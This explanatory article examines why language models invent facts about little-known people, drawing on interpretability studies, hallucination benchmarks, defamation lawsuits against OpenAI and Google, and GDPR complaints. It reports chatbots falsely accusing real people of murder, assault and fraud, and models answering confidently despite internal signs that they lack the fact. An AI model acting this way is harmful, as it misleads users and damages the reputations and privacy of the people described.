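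The researchers then changed the strength of the features to test their effects. When they boosted the unfamiliar-name features, the chat version of the model refused to answer questions about subjects it knew. When they boosted the familiar-name features, it made up facts about subjects it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The features came from the model before chat training, so that training seems to have used a signal that was already there. The unfamiliar-name features also disrupted the links that normally carry facts from a name to the place where the answer goes. Zucchet and colleagues' small models had to form such links before they could learn about individuals.

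Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where refusal was the default:

1. A question from a user activates "can't answer" features, which push the model towards declining.
2. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features.
3. With the refusal out of the way, the model gives the likeliest answer it has.

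When the researchers asked the model which sport Michael Jordan plays, it answered basketball. When they asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up name, it responded that it had no record of him. After they switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model answered that he played chess.

The same thing can happen without interference if a name is only half familiar. The researchers asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, and the model named a famous one that he didn't write. They think his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal even though the model couldn't recall any of his papers. The mechanism responds to whether the name is familiar, which doesn't reliably show whether the model has the fact in question. This might also be why a model gave the wrong academic society for Sarita Adve instead of declining to answer.

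If this is right, a model is more likely to invent answers about private people who share a name with someone famous than about people with unusual names, though neither experiment tested this. Both experiments used models that are now old, and Anthropic's researchers said their method produced a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Ignorance that the model detects but doesn't mention

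More recent models also contain a signal that they do not know something, but they often answer anyway. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, asking about each fact eight times in Arabic and eight times in English. They counted a fact as known if at least three quarters of the valid answers were right, and as unknown if fewer than a quarter were. Depending on the model and language, between 67 and 93 per cent of the facts were unknown.

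For three of the models, the researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple statistical test applied to a model's internal activity before it writes anything. Given one question the model could answer and one it always got wrong, the probe correctly distinguished them 89 to 95 per cent of the time. Using only the length of the questions or the popularity of their subjects worked no more than 60 per cent of the time, so the probe was detecting more than these clues.

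The table compares the probe with how often each model expressed any doubt about facts it didn't know. A model counts as expressing doubt about a fact if at least one of its eight answers included a phrase such as "I don't know".

| Model | Probe ranks a known and an unknown fact correctly | Doubt about unknown facts, in Arabic | Doubt about unknown facts, in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 51.5% | 5.0% |
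| Gemma-4-12B | 92% | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89% | 4.7% | 0.1% |

The two Gemma models almost never expressed doubt in English about facts they lacked, although a simple test of their internal activity could usually detect that a fact was missing. The other two models also expressed doubt more often in Arabic than in English. Qwen3.6-35B did so for 70.1 per cent of its unknown facts in Arabic and 21.4 per cent in English. Someone who asks about the same person in two languages may therefore get "I don't know" in one and an invented answer in the other.

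These figures probably understate how often the models could decline to answer, because the prompt asked for a concise answer and didn't mention that declining was acceptable. Training that rewards guessing over abstaining may also have trained the models to ignore the signal. Much of the problem seems to be how models use the signal, which developers can change.

A developer could use a probe to decide when a model should decline to answer, but the probe would still miss many people the model doesn't know. Suppose it catches 85 per cent of them and wrongly flags 15 per cent of the people the model does know, which is roughly the quality of the probe for Gemma-4-12B. If users ask about 100 people and the model doesn't know 80 of them, it would answer questions about 12 of those 80 and 17 of the 20 it knows. So about 41 per cent of the people it answers questions about would still be people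 it doesn't know. The share could be higher in practice, because Aijaz and colleagues tested the probe only on clear cases and left out facts that a model sometimes got right.

### Asking a second model

Checking one chatbot's answer by asking another often won't help, because models largely lack the same facts. Aijaz and colleagues measured the overlap between two models' unknown facts by dividing the number unknown to both by the number unknown to at least one. Between models from different developers, the overlap was 0.75 to 0.91. For known facts, it was only 0.16 to 0.61.

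Much of this difference would arise by chance. If two models each miss a random 80 per cent of facts, 64 per cent of facts will be missed by both and 96 per cent by at least one, so their unknown facts will overlap by 0.64/0.96, or 0.67. Their known facts will overlap by only 0.04/0.36, or 0.11. The models in the study shared their knowledge more strongly than their ignorance once chance is taken into account, as their known facts overlapped 5 to 12 times as much as chance would predict and their unknown facts 1.1 to 1.6 times as much.

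For someone choosing a chatbot, though, the raw overlap matters more. If one model didn't know a fact, there was a 76 to 99 per cent chance that a model from another developer didn't know it either. The facts were about notable subjects, and a private person with no encyclopedia article is presumably unknown to all the models. If they all guess his birthplace from his surname, they may well agree, and a user could mistake this for confirmation. (The study measured whether models lacked the same facts, not whether they gave the same wrong answers.)

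### When a good guess looks like knowledge

Tests that only check a model's answers can mistake group-based guesses for knowledge. If a model always answers "Bulgaria" when asked where a man was born, because of his surname, Aijaz and colleagues' method would count his birthplace as known if he was born in Bulgaria and as unknown if he was born in Portugal, though the model has the same evidence either way.

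A probe trained on these labels could learn to recognise questions that are easy to guess as well as questions the model can answer from memory. That would be good enough for someone who cares only about accuracy, but not for a developer who wants the model to tell users when an answer comes from group figures, because the model would fail to label its best-founded guesses as guesses.

The familiar-name features are more promising for this purpose because they respond to the name rather than to whether the answer is right. Another option, suggested by GPT-4o's poor results on occupation, is to ask for the man's occupation too. A model that can give his birthplace but not his occupation is probably guessing. No published test on private people supports either method.

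### Invented things and obscure ones

Researchers can avoid lucky guesses by asking about things that don't exist, as Staufer and Morehouse did with names. Jung and Gonen (2026) did this on a much larger scale in *PHANTOMBENCH*, with 62,411 invented terms, events, works and places. They recombined parts of real ones to make phrases such as "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", and dropped any phrase that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They tested 23 models, six of them on the full set, and used another model to judge whether each answer was an abstention.

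The wording of the question made a large difference. The six models treated the thing as real 16.2 per cent of the time when asked whether it existed, but made something up 33.4 per cent of the time when asked what it was, which presumes that it exists. Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of the newest models in the study, accepted 9 per cent of a sample of invented events, works and places as real, but gave a location for 28 per cent of them. A smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, said that the "Delta Air train crash" had happened in North Tarrytown, New York.

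Jung and Gonen left people out to avoid privacy problems, but the effect of wording probably carries over to them. People ask a chatbot where a new neighbour is from or what he does, rarely whether he exists, and these questions presume that there is something to know. That presumption is even harder for a model to reject when the question is about a private person, because he does exist. His name also looks normal, whereas some of the invented phrases, such as "Hama Battle of Fort", look odd. To protect him, a model therefore has to recognise that he is real and that it has no information about him, rather than detect a fake.

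The definition of abstention also matters when a model is asked about a stranger. Jung and Gonen counted a response as an abstention if the model said it was unsure and then guessed the phrase's meaning from its parts. By that standard, an estimate based on someone's surname would also count as an abstention if the model labelled it as an estimate. The study would therefore score the response as a success, even though people who object to any guess about a stranger would consider it a failure.

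A model can abstain from answering and still state something false. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found false information about something related in 11 of them. Mistral 7B, for example, responded that it knew of no well-known Delta Air train crash, then described a shuttle-train collision at Los Angeles airport. A model might likewise respond that it doesn't know a person and then describe someone with a similar name.

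Models may do worse with real but obscure subjects than with invented ones. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) includes 350 short questions, 200 of which allow a direct comparison. Half of these 200 concern artworks and research papers that don't exist, and half concern little-known real ones, such as works from a local gallery or papers with fewer than 50 citations. Both halves use the same question templates. Models abstained more often on the invented items and made more things up about the obscure ones.

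Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title has no consistent trace in the training text, while an obscure real one often has some. They call the case of the obscure real title a "dangerous middle zone", where a model has just enough information for a guess to seem worthwhile. This fits Anthropic's account of half-familiar names, though Fan and colleagues compared only the models' answers, not their internal workings.

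This is compatible with PhantomBench, although the two seem to conflict at first. Jung and Gonen found that models' abstention rates on invented things correlated strongly with their rates on rare real things (0.78, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and much less with their rates on common ones (0.31). They conclude that invented things can stand in for rare ones. But a correlation shows only that the rates rise and fall together. If one model abstains on 90 per cent of invented things and 60 per cent of rare ones, and another abstains on 60 and 30 per cent, the correlation is perfect even though both models do much worse on the rare ones.

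Tests with invented names may therefore make models look more careful than they are with some real people. A local councillor, an academic with a few papers or someone a newspaper mentioned once would be most at risk. Someone with no public trace may be safer, unless they share a name with someone better known.

### Does reasoning help?

Many current models can reason in writing before they answer, which might help them notice that they don't know, but the evidence for this is mixed. On Fan and colleagues' short questions, GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more often with reasoning than without, especially on obscure subjects, but DeepSeek's models showed the opposite pattern. Jung and Gonen found that reasoning models made more things up than most of the other models they tested. However, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B made up less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one.

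Aijaz and colleagues measured how much models reasoned about each question. Gemma-4-12B wrote an average of 1,062 tokens when it didn't know an answer in Arabic and 561 when it did. The difference suggests that something in the model was responding to its ignorance. But at least 98.8 per cent of the models' reasoning about unknown facts led to a wrong answer. Reasoning can't retrieve a fact that was never in the training text, and reasoning about a stranger may only help the model build a plausible case from his name.

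### What current scores measure

The most up-to-date scores come from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing for declining. The net score runs from −100 to 100. This scoring matches Kalai's with t = 0.5, so it rewards any group-based guess with a base rate above 50 per cent.

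When the test came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page. The company then removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 on the new version and answers 79 per cent of the questions correctly.

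The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. It isn't the share of all answers that are wrong. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model didn't get right:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4 per cent. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, is next at 8 per cent. A small model can do well on this measure by declining to answer nearly every question. The table compares Claude Fable 5.2 with an imaginary small model on 100 questions. Fable's figures are estimates based on the assumption that its net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

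| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Share wrong, counting only right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 13% |
| Imaginary small model | 10 | 7 | 83 | 8% | 41% |

Fable is much the better choice for questions about the subjects in the test, because most of its answers are right. But a model has no knowledge of a private stranger to draw on, so the hallucination rate is more relevant for questions about one. By this estimate, when Fable can't answer a question correctly, it gives a wrong answer more often than it declines to answer. A low rate is possible, at least for questions about professional subjects, since both Gemini models have one. The test can't show whether they would decline as often when asked for a stranger's birthplace, where a guess is much more likely to be right.

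OpenAI used to publish scores on PersonQA, a set of questions based on publicly available facts about individuals. Its system card (a report on a model's safety and abilities) for *ChatGPT agent* gave the shares of both right and wrong answers. In the April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, o3 got 59 per cent right and 33 per cent wrong, while the older o1 got 47 per cent right and 16 per cent wrong. So o3 gave more right answers than o1, but also about twice as many wrong ones. If these are shares of all the questions, o3's hallucination rate by Artificial Analysis's definition was about 80 per cent and o1's about 30 per cent.

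PersonQA doesn't appear in the hallucination sections of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) or of the card for GPT-6 Astra. The company now measures errors in conversations where users had reported a factual mistake, and OpenAI (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer errors in them than GPT-5.6 Sol. This method is closer to real use than a quiz, but it depends on users noticing mistakes. Someone who asks about a stranger often can't tell that the answer is wrong, and the stranger usually never sees it. Even PersonQA covered only people with public records, so none of these scores shows how a model treats someone it has never read about.

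### Looking the person up

A model that can search the web has less need to recognise on its own that it does not know a person. Jung and Gonen noticed that search often helped commercial chatbots decline to answer questions about invented things, probably because it found nothing. An empty result would be just as useful when the question is about a private person. Jung and Gonen add that search may help less outside English, and that privacy rules prevent some systems from searching at all.

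Search is less reliable when it does find something. In Fan and colleagues' main test, models answered questions about law, medicine, research and programming over several turns and had to cite sources. Search lowered Claude Opus 4.5's overall hallucination rate from 60 to 30 per cent. On research questions, the share of its claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6 to 7.0 per cent, but 29.5 per cent of its claims still included something the source didn't support. GPT-5.2 with reasoning improved about as much on references, but 51.6 per cent of its claims went beyond the source.

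A model searching for a person can also find a genuine page about someone else with the same name. If that page is the only result, the model may assume the two are the same person. For a private person, that could be worse than finding nothing, because it could lead the model to answer a question it would otherwise have declined.

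## Defamation: who answers for a false statement about a named person

A model that answers when it should decline may accuse a real person of something they didn't do. Defamation law lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputation, and since 2023 a few have used it to sue AI companies. Reason's *Large Libel Models*, a page of posts by the law professor Eugene Volokh, counts at least nine such claims in American courts.

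### What a person has to prove

Judge Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, lists five things that a plaintiff must show under Delaware law:

1. The statement is defamatory, which roughly means that it would make others think worse of the plaintiff.
2. The defendant published it to a third party.
3. It refers to the plaintiff.
4. The third party would understand its defamatory meaning.
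5. It caused injury.

The statement must also be false. Telling one other person counts as publication, so a chatbot's answer to a single user can be enough, unless the user is asking about himself.

American plaintiffs also have to prove fault, and the standard depends on whether they are public figures. Under a rule from a 1964 Supreme Court decision, public figures must prove "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence. This means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, not that the defendant felt ill will. Some people are public figures only in connection with a particular controversy. For a private person, it can be enough to prove negligence, which means that the defendant didn't take reasonable care to get the facts right.

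Nearly all long-tail people are private, so they usually get the easier standard of negligence. But if the statement concerns a matter of public interest, a plaintiff who proves only negligence can recover only for harm he can show, because the court won't presume any. That is a serious obstacle for someone whose name comes up in a handful of conversations he never sees.

AI companies probably can't rely on Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The law professors Volokh and Bambauer think it doesn't cover AI-generated text, and Google didn't invoke it when moving to dismiss Starbuck's case.

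### An accusation the reader didn't believe

Mark Walters, who hosts a radio show about gun rights, lost the first of these lawsuits to reach judgment. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation. After several failed attempts, according to the media-law blog Inforrm, ChatGPT produced a fictitious answer that accused Walters of embezzlement. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, found this suspicious and knew within 90 minutes that it was false.

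Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In May 2025 the court ruled for the company without a trial, on three grounds, each sufficient on its own. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, sets out all three.

The court first held that the answer had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken it as fact. Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up. He also knew that the lawsuit was more recent than the model's training data.

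Walters also failed to prove fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. He argued that it was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would make mistakes. The court replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however hard it tried to prevent errors. Because the court treated Walters as a public figure, he also had to show actual malice. He couldn't, since he hadn't challenged expert testimony that OpenAI led the industry in its efforts to reduce errors.

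Finally, Walters had no damages to recover. He admitted under questioning that the answer hadn't harmed him, and he couldn't get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

The first ground depends heavily on Riehl, who was unusually well placed to spot the error. A landlord who asks a chatbot about a prospective tenant has no such inside knowledge. Inforrm expects the court's assumption about readers to become harder to sustain as people trust AI more. Volokh argues that a statement can be defamatory even if readers know there is a considerable risk of error, as when someone passes on a rumour but warns that it may not be true.

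A private plaintiff might also have a stronger negligence claim with the evidence that Walters lacked. For example, the plaintiff could point to the two Gemini models with very low hallucination rates on the AA-Omniscience test and argue that a careful developer would have trained its model to decline to answer as often as they do. The developer could fairly reply that the test covers professional subjects rather than private people. Goldman's blog adds that if courts judge care by industry practice, a company as large as OpenAI will more or less set its own standard.

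### A claim that only has to be possible

*When ChatGPT Lies*, published by the law firm Benesch in June 2026, described the early plaintiffs as struggling, often because of disclaimers or a lack of proven harm. On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams refused Google's request to dismiss a case brought by one of them, Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist. Starbuck had sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements that its AI tools made about him between August and October 2025. According to these statements, several women had accused him of sexual assault, he had a criminal record, and he had once shot a man in the leg. Google doesn't contend that any of this is true.

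When a defendant asks a Delaware court to dismiss a case, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks only whether he could possibly win. This low bar explains most of the decision. To show publication, for instance, Starbuck alleged that Google's AI had produced output stating that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he couldn't call its AI unreliable and then rely on that output. Adams replied that it was possible that the AI had tracked its users and reported the number correctly.

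The number is weak evidence because, like Claude's explanations of "Suchitra", it is predicted text. A chatbot doesn't normally have access to a count of what it has told other people. Starbuck's complaint has the same problem where it quotes Google's AI as admitting to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him. He has better evidence of publication in the two people who approached him about things they had learned from Google's AI, though he will have to identify them.

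Google relied on *Walters*, but Adams found that it didn't fit Starbuck's case. The Georgia court had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, which hadn't yet happened in Starbuck's case. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement, so the claim might have survived there even with a reader as sceptical as Riehl. Walters had argued only that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could make mistakes, whereas Starbuck says he told Google that its AI was making false statements about him.

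Starbuck also didn't have to show that he had lost money. Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where he lives, requires a plaintiff to allege actual damage. Adams held that emotional distress was enough, and Starbuck had said he feared that someone would attack him or his family because of the accusations. This could also help private people, who may find it easier to prove distress than a lost job.

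Adams did not decide who should win. Google had assumed, for the purposes of its motion, that an AI's output can be defamatory, and in a footnote she took no position on whether Starbuck's claim is viable. He still has to prove that the people responsible at Google acted with actual malice. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) notes that his earlier lawsuit against Meta settled, so it produced no ruling on these questions either.

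### Whose statement is it?

A Munich court has gone further than American courts in treating an AI's words as the company's own. In May 2026, it granted two publishing companies a preliminary injunction against Google (LG München I, 2026). When someone typed the name of the publishers' online shop, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview, a summary that Google places with the search results, then began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices, including tricking customers into subscriptions. It cited a law firm's article that was about a different company and didn't mention the publishers.

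Google argued that it was only pointing to other people's content. Under German case law, a search engine that lists a defamatory page is liable only if it fails to act after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The court held that this rule didn't apply to the overview, because the overview presented its findings in its own words and structure and included claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had also chosen to offer the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

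The court also worried about leaving people with no remedy. The publishers couldn't sue the owners of the linked pages, because those owners had never made the accusation. The concern applies even more clearly when a chatbot makes something up about a stranger, since the statement may have no human author.

An injunction doesn't require fault under German law, so the publishers didn't have to prove that Google had been careless. If Google repeats the statements, it faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Google had already stopped showing them, but the court thought the algorithms might produce them again and wanted a binding promise, which Google hadn't given. The ruling protects companies rather than individuals, though the court weighed their reputation against free expression much as it would a person's.

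The Munich ruling isn't final. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reported in mid-June that Google was contesting it. A Berlin court took a different view on 1 June, four days after the Munich decision. According to the law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the Berlin court held that users understand AI search summaries as drawn from other websites, and that the operator merely provides the technical framework. That case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so the two rulings don't directly conflict. The Berlin court's reasoning would do little to help a developer whose model guessed from a surname, because the developer would have no other website to point to.

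### What a disclaimer can do

Chatbots and AI search tools usually carry a warning that they can make mistakes. In *Walters* the court treated the warnings as evidence that Riehl couldn't reasonably have believed the answer and that OpenAI had taken care. But that court knew exactly what Riehl had seen. In Starbuck's case, Adams had no evidence of what Google's warnings said, how prominent they were or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them, so she left the question of their effect for later. She added that Google had cited no case on whether a disclaimer protects a company that deliberately makes false statements, as Starbuck claims Google did.

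The same dispute came up in Illinois, where James Keene sued Google after its AI Overviews stated that he was serving a life sentence, in one version for murdering three women. Keene is a former FBI operative whose story became *Black Bird*, a television series about a prisoner who befriends a suspected serial killer to get a confession. The AI may have confused the two men. Google argued that the overviews weren't statements of fact, partly because of a warning that AI "may include mistakes". According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed in September 2026 and found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared.

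In Munich, Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court answered that a false statement doesn't become harmless just because somebody could check it. Newspapers are liable for a false headline even though readers could read the full article. The court also said the overview would lose much of its value if people had to check every link. However, it noted that the overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so a clear warning within the text could lead to a different result.

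Readers can't tell from a general disclaimer which answers to doubt. Suppose a chatbot is right 95 per cent of the time and shows the same warning under every answer. A landlord who reads that a prospective tenant has a fraud conviction knows only that about one answer in 20 is wrong, and he may well turn the tenant away. The warning might mislead him, because the error rate is probably far higher for accusations against people the chatbot has no information about. The statement "I have no information about this man" would be much more useful, because it applies to the answer he is reading. No court in these cases has considered such a label.

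### Telling the company first

Complaining to the company can strengthen a case, because the company then knows about a particular mistake rather than only that its model makes mistakes. Starbuck raised the problem publicly in December 2023, when Google's chatbot was called Bard, and again in February 2024, after it had become Gemini. He wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The first of the 22 statements in his lawsuit dates from 14 August.

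Adams hadn't seen the letters and didn't know which statements they covered, but she held that they might have identified the same falsehoods and reached people at Google who could have corrected them but chose not to. If Starbuck can prove this, it would be evidence of actual malice. Google's lawyers will presumably argue that stopping a model from repeating one false accusation doesn't stop it from producing another, and the 22 statements do vary widely.

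Keene's case rests even more on notice. He says he first complained in May 2025, and that Google privately apologised and attributed the statements to an unknown error by its AI. According to his amended complaint of October 2026, the overviews still contained false claims about him in late September, including that he was a "former drug-dealing kingpin". Durkin treats him as a limited public figure, so Keene needs to show that Google knew of the falsehoods or acted recklessly. Google hadn't answered Keene's allegations when Bot Mutiny reported on the complaint.

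The Munich court thought a company's duty to check an AI's statement might begin only when someone complains. It didn't have to decide, because the publishers had complained twice. Google first told them it couldn't process complaints sent to the email address they had used, then asked for more information three weeks after they first wrote. The court said Google could have checked the overview against its cited pages without contacting anyone. It also refused to limit this duty to obvious violations, so in Germany a complaint about an AI overview is more useful than one about an ordinary search result.

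Private people can't complain about answers they don't know about. Chatbots also vary their answers, which makes a false one hard to find. Suppose a model accuses a man of fraud in one answer out of 100. If 50 people ask about him in a year, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them reads the accusation. If he becomes suspicious and asks ten times himself, he has less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. He may therefore have the easier standard of fault to meet but no evidence. Starbuck and Keene, by contrast, found many examples and heard about more from other people.

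### Three sentences about a stranger

None of these cases depended on a group-based guess. ChatGPT invented the charge against Walters, and Google's AI apparently mixed up the Munich publishers with another company. The closest to a group-based guess is the claim by Google's AI that Starbuck took part in the US Capitol riot on 6 January 2021, since text about conservative activists may often mention the riot. If so, the guess was still very poor, because only a tiny share of conservative activists entered the building. Adams did not need to ask why the AI made the claim.

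The plaintiffs weren't long-tail people either. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who is much closer to being one, complained under data protection law instead. To see how defamation law would treat a guess about a stranger, suppose a letting agent asks a chatbot about a private man whose surname ends in -kov. He was born in Portugal and has no criminal record. The chatbot might give any of these answers:

1. "He has a conviction for fraud."
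2. "He was born in Bulgaria."
3. "I have no information about him, but people in his occupation have three times the usual rate of fraud convictions."

Defamation law covers the first answer because it is false, would damage the man's reputation, and was given to a third party, the agent. In the United States, the man would have to show that the developer was negligent and, in many cases, that the answer harmed him, for example because he lost the flat. The developer couldn't defend the accusation as a reasonable guess if, as in the earlier fraud example, only three in 1,000 people in the man's occupation have such a conviction.

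He might find it easier to get an injunction in Germany, where the Munich court required Google to show that its damaging factual claims were true. A developer whose model had no information about him could not do this. In England he would have to show that the statement caused serious harm to his reputation or was likely to. According to Inforrm, this would be difficult if only one person read the statement and didn't believe it. His case would be stronger if an agent believed it and turned him down. English courts have not yet settled who counts as the publisher of an AI's answer.

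The second answer is also false, but people don't think worse of a man for being born in Bulgaria. The Munich publishers had a similar problem when they tried to stop Google from claiming that they worked with a debt-collection agency. The court didn't consider this damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers hadn't shown that it was false, so they lost on that point. Context can make a harmless detail harmful. If the man had told the agent that he was born in Portugal, the chatbot's answer might make him look like a liar. But defamation law usually won't cover a wrong guess about someone's birthplace, first language or spouse's name, which are the guesses that models are most likely to make from a name.

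It is hard to say how a court would treat the third answer. If its figure is right, the whole answer is true, and a statement about a large group doesn't normally defame each member. But the agent asked about one man and may take the answer as a hint that he is dishonest. American courts can hold a speaker liable for implying a false fact, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that adding "in my opinion" doesn't prevent this. The man's lawyer would argue that the chatbot had no reason to mention fraud unless it was relevant to him. The developer would point to the disclaimer of any knowledge about him at the start of the answer.

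The developer has somewhat stronger arguments under German law. The Munich judgment cites a rule that a conclusion counts as opinion if an average reader can see that it is conjecture, and opinions get more protection than factual claims. It also says that courts can't ban an implied claim unless it is factual and the text practically forces readers to infer it. Readers don't have to conclude from a rate of three in 1,000 that the man is a fraudster.

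The same court, however, banned Google's opinion that the publishers' practices were dubious, because it was based on a false connection between them and another company. The court also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than usual, because an algorithm had produced the opinion and it didn't express anyone's conviction. A developer would therefore be in a much weaker position if its model had made up the figure of "three times the usual rate".

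The wording may matter as much as the label. "About three in 1,000 people in his occupation have a fraud conviction" gives the same information as the third answer, but makes it clear that the man almost certainly has none. It is also harder to turn into an accusation. If the agent still leaves out the label and tells the flat's owner that the man is a fraudster, the agent has made his own defamatory statement, and the man can sue him for it whatever a court decides about the chatbot's answer.

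## Data protection: must a guess about a person be accurate?

Defamation law usually doesn't cover a false statement that harms nobody's reputation, such as a wrong birthplace, but European data protection law might. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires organisations to keep the personal data they handle accurate, and people can rely on this rule without showing that an error damaged them. The rule could therefore cover far more of a chatbot's guesses than defamation law does.

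### A father accused of murder

In August 2024, Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder a third, and had received a 21-year prison sentence. Nobody has ever accused Holmen, a private individual, of a crime. But he does have three sons and come from Trondheim, where ChatGPT set the story. ChatGPT also got the age gap between his sons roughly right.

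In March 2025 noyb (2025), a privacy group based in Vienna, complained on his behalf to Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority. The complaint relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, under which an organisation must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate personal data without delay. It asks the authority to do three things:

- order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune its model (train it further) to give accurate results about Holmen
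- restrict OpenAI's use of his data during the investigation
- fine the company.

Holmen had already complained to OpenAI and received a template reply. OpenAI later told the BBC that it was reviewing the case, which concerned a version of ChatGPT it had since improved by adding online search (*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*).

The complaint moves quickly from the false answer to a breach of the law, but Article 5(1)(d) requires reasonable steps, not perfection. OpenAI can therefore argue, as it did successfully against Mark Walters, that one false answer doesn't prove carelessness. A regulator could reply that training a model to decline questions about people it has no facts about is a reasonable step, since some models already decline often. Declining would also suit Holmen better than "accurate results", because a model can describe a private man accurately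 only if it has facts about him, and he may not want it to have any.

Base rates alone are unlikely to explain the true details about Holmen. Trondheim has about 4 per cent of Norway's population. If one Norwegian father in five has exactly three children, and one in eight of those has only sons, then about one father in 1,000 is from Trondheim and has three sons. The details therefore seem to show that the model had information about Holmen, but he may have supplied clues himself. He had made several searches that day, including one for his brother, and the BBC reports that noyb acknowledged these could have influenced the answer. The searches also produced several other stories, all of them wrong, and the more stories a model writes, the more likely it is that one will contain a few correct details.

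Nobody outside noyb can check this, because the group released only a screenshot. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*, noyb says that ChatGPT's memory function was off and that other accounts could produce the same answer, but it hasn't shared evidence. The outlet tried ChatGPT and four other chatbots and couldn't reproduce the accusation. When noyb searched newspaper archives, it found no murder case connected with Holmen's name.

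The case was still pending in late November 2026, according to a log kept by noyb. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country of a company's main European office normally takes the lead. The complaint argued that Norway should handle the case because OpenAI's Dublin office was mostly a sales operation with no real power over the model. That argument seems to have failed, because the Irish Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority by June 2025, according to the same log.

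### A wrong date of birth

An earlier complaint was about a wrong date of birth, an error that hardly anyone would call harmful. ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong date for a public figure instead of saying that it didn't have the right one. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024) describes the case without naming the complainant, but Max Schrems, the group's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that it was him.

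Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. OpenAI refused, saying it could only block answers to certain prompts, such as those containing his name, and that this would also block all other information about him. It also didn't tell him what data it held or where the date had come from, although the GDPR gives people a right to ask. Lomas (2024), in *Austria*, notes that OpenAI's privacy policy said it might be unable to correct every inaccuracy and offered removal instead.

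A private person would lose very little from removal, because ChatGPT has no accurate information about him. For Schrems, removal would also take away accurate information about his work, which the public has an interest in finding. A filter that matches only a name would affect everyone else with that name.

The group's lawyer Maartje de Graaf argued that a system that can't produce accurate results shouldn't generate data about individuals at all. Taken literally, this would stop every current chatbot from answering questions about anybody, including heads of government, since all chatbots make some mistakes. But the complaint doesn't depend on so strict a rule, because ChatGPT could have responded that it didn't know the date.

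Schrems complained in Austria, and his case has also gone to Ireland. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that the Austrian authority tried conciliation, decided in September 2024 that the case wasn't for Austria alone to handle, and that the Irish regulator passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still listed the case as pending in October 2026, two years and five months after Schrems filed it.

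### Is a guess about a named person personal data?

The accuracy rule applies only to personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The EU's Court of Justice interprets this definition broadly. In *Nowak* (2017), it held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data, because opinions and assessments count if their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person.

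A guess about a person can be personal data even when it is wrong. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, notes in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that people may be able to extract "accurate or inaccurate (because statistically inferred) personal data" from an AI model. "He was born in Bulgaria" is therefore very probably personal data about the man it describes, if the user and the context make clear who he is.

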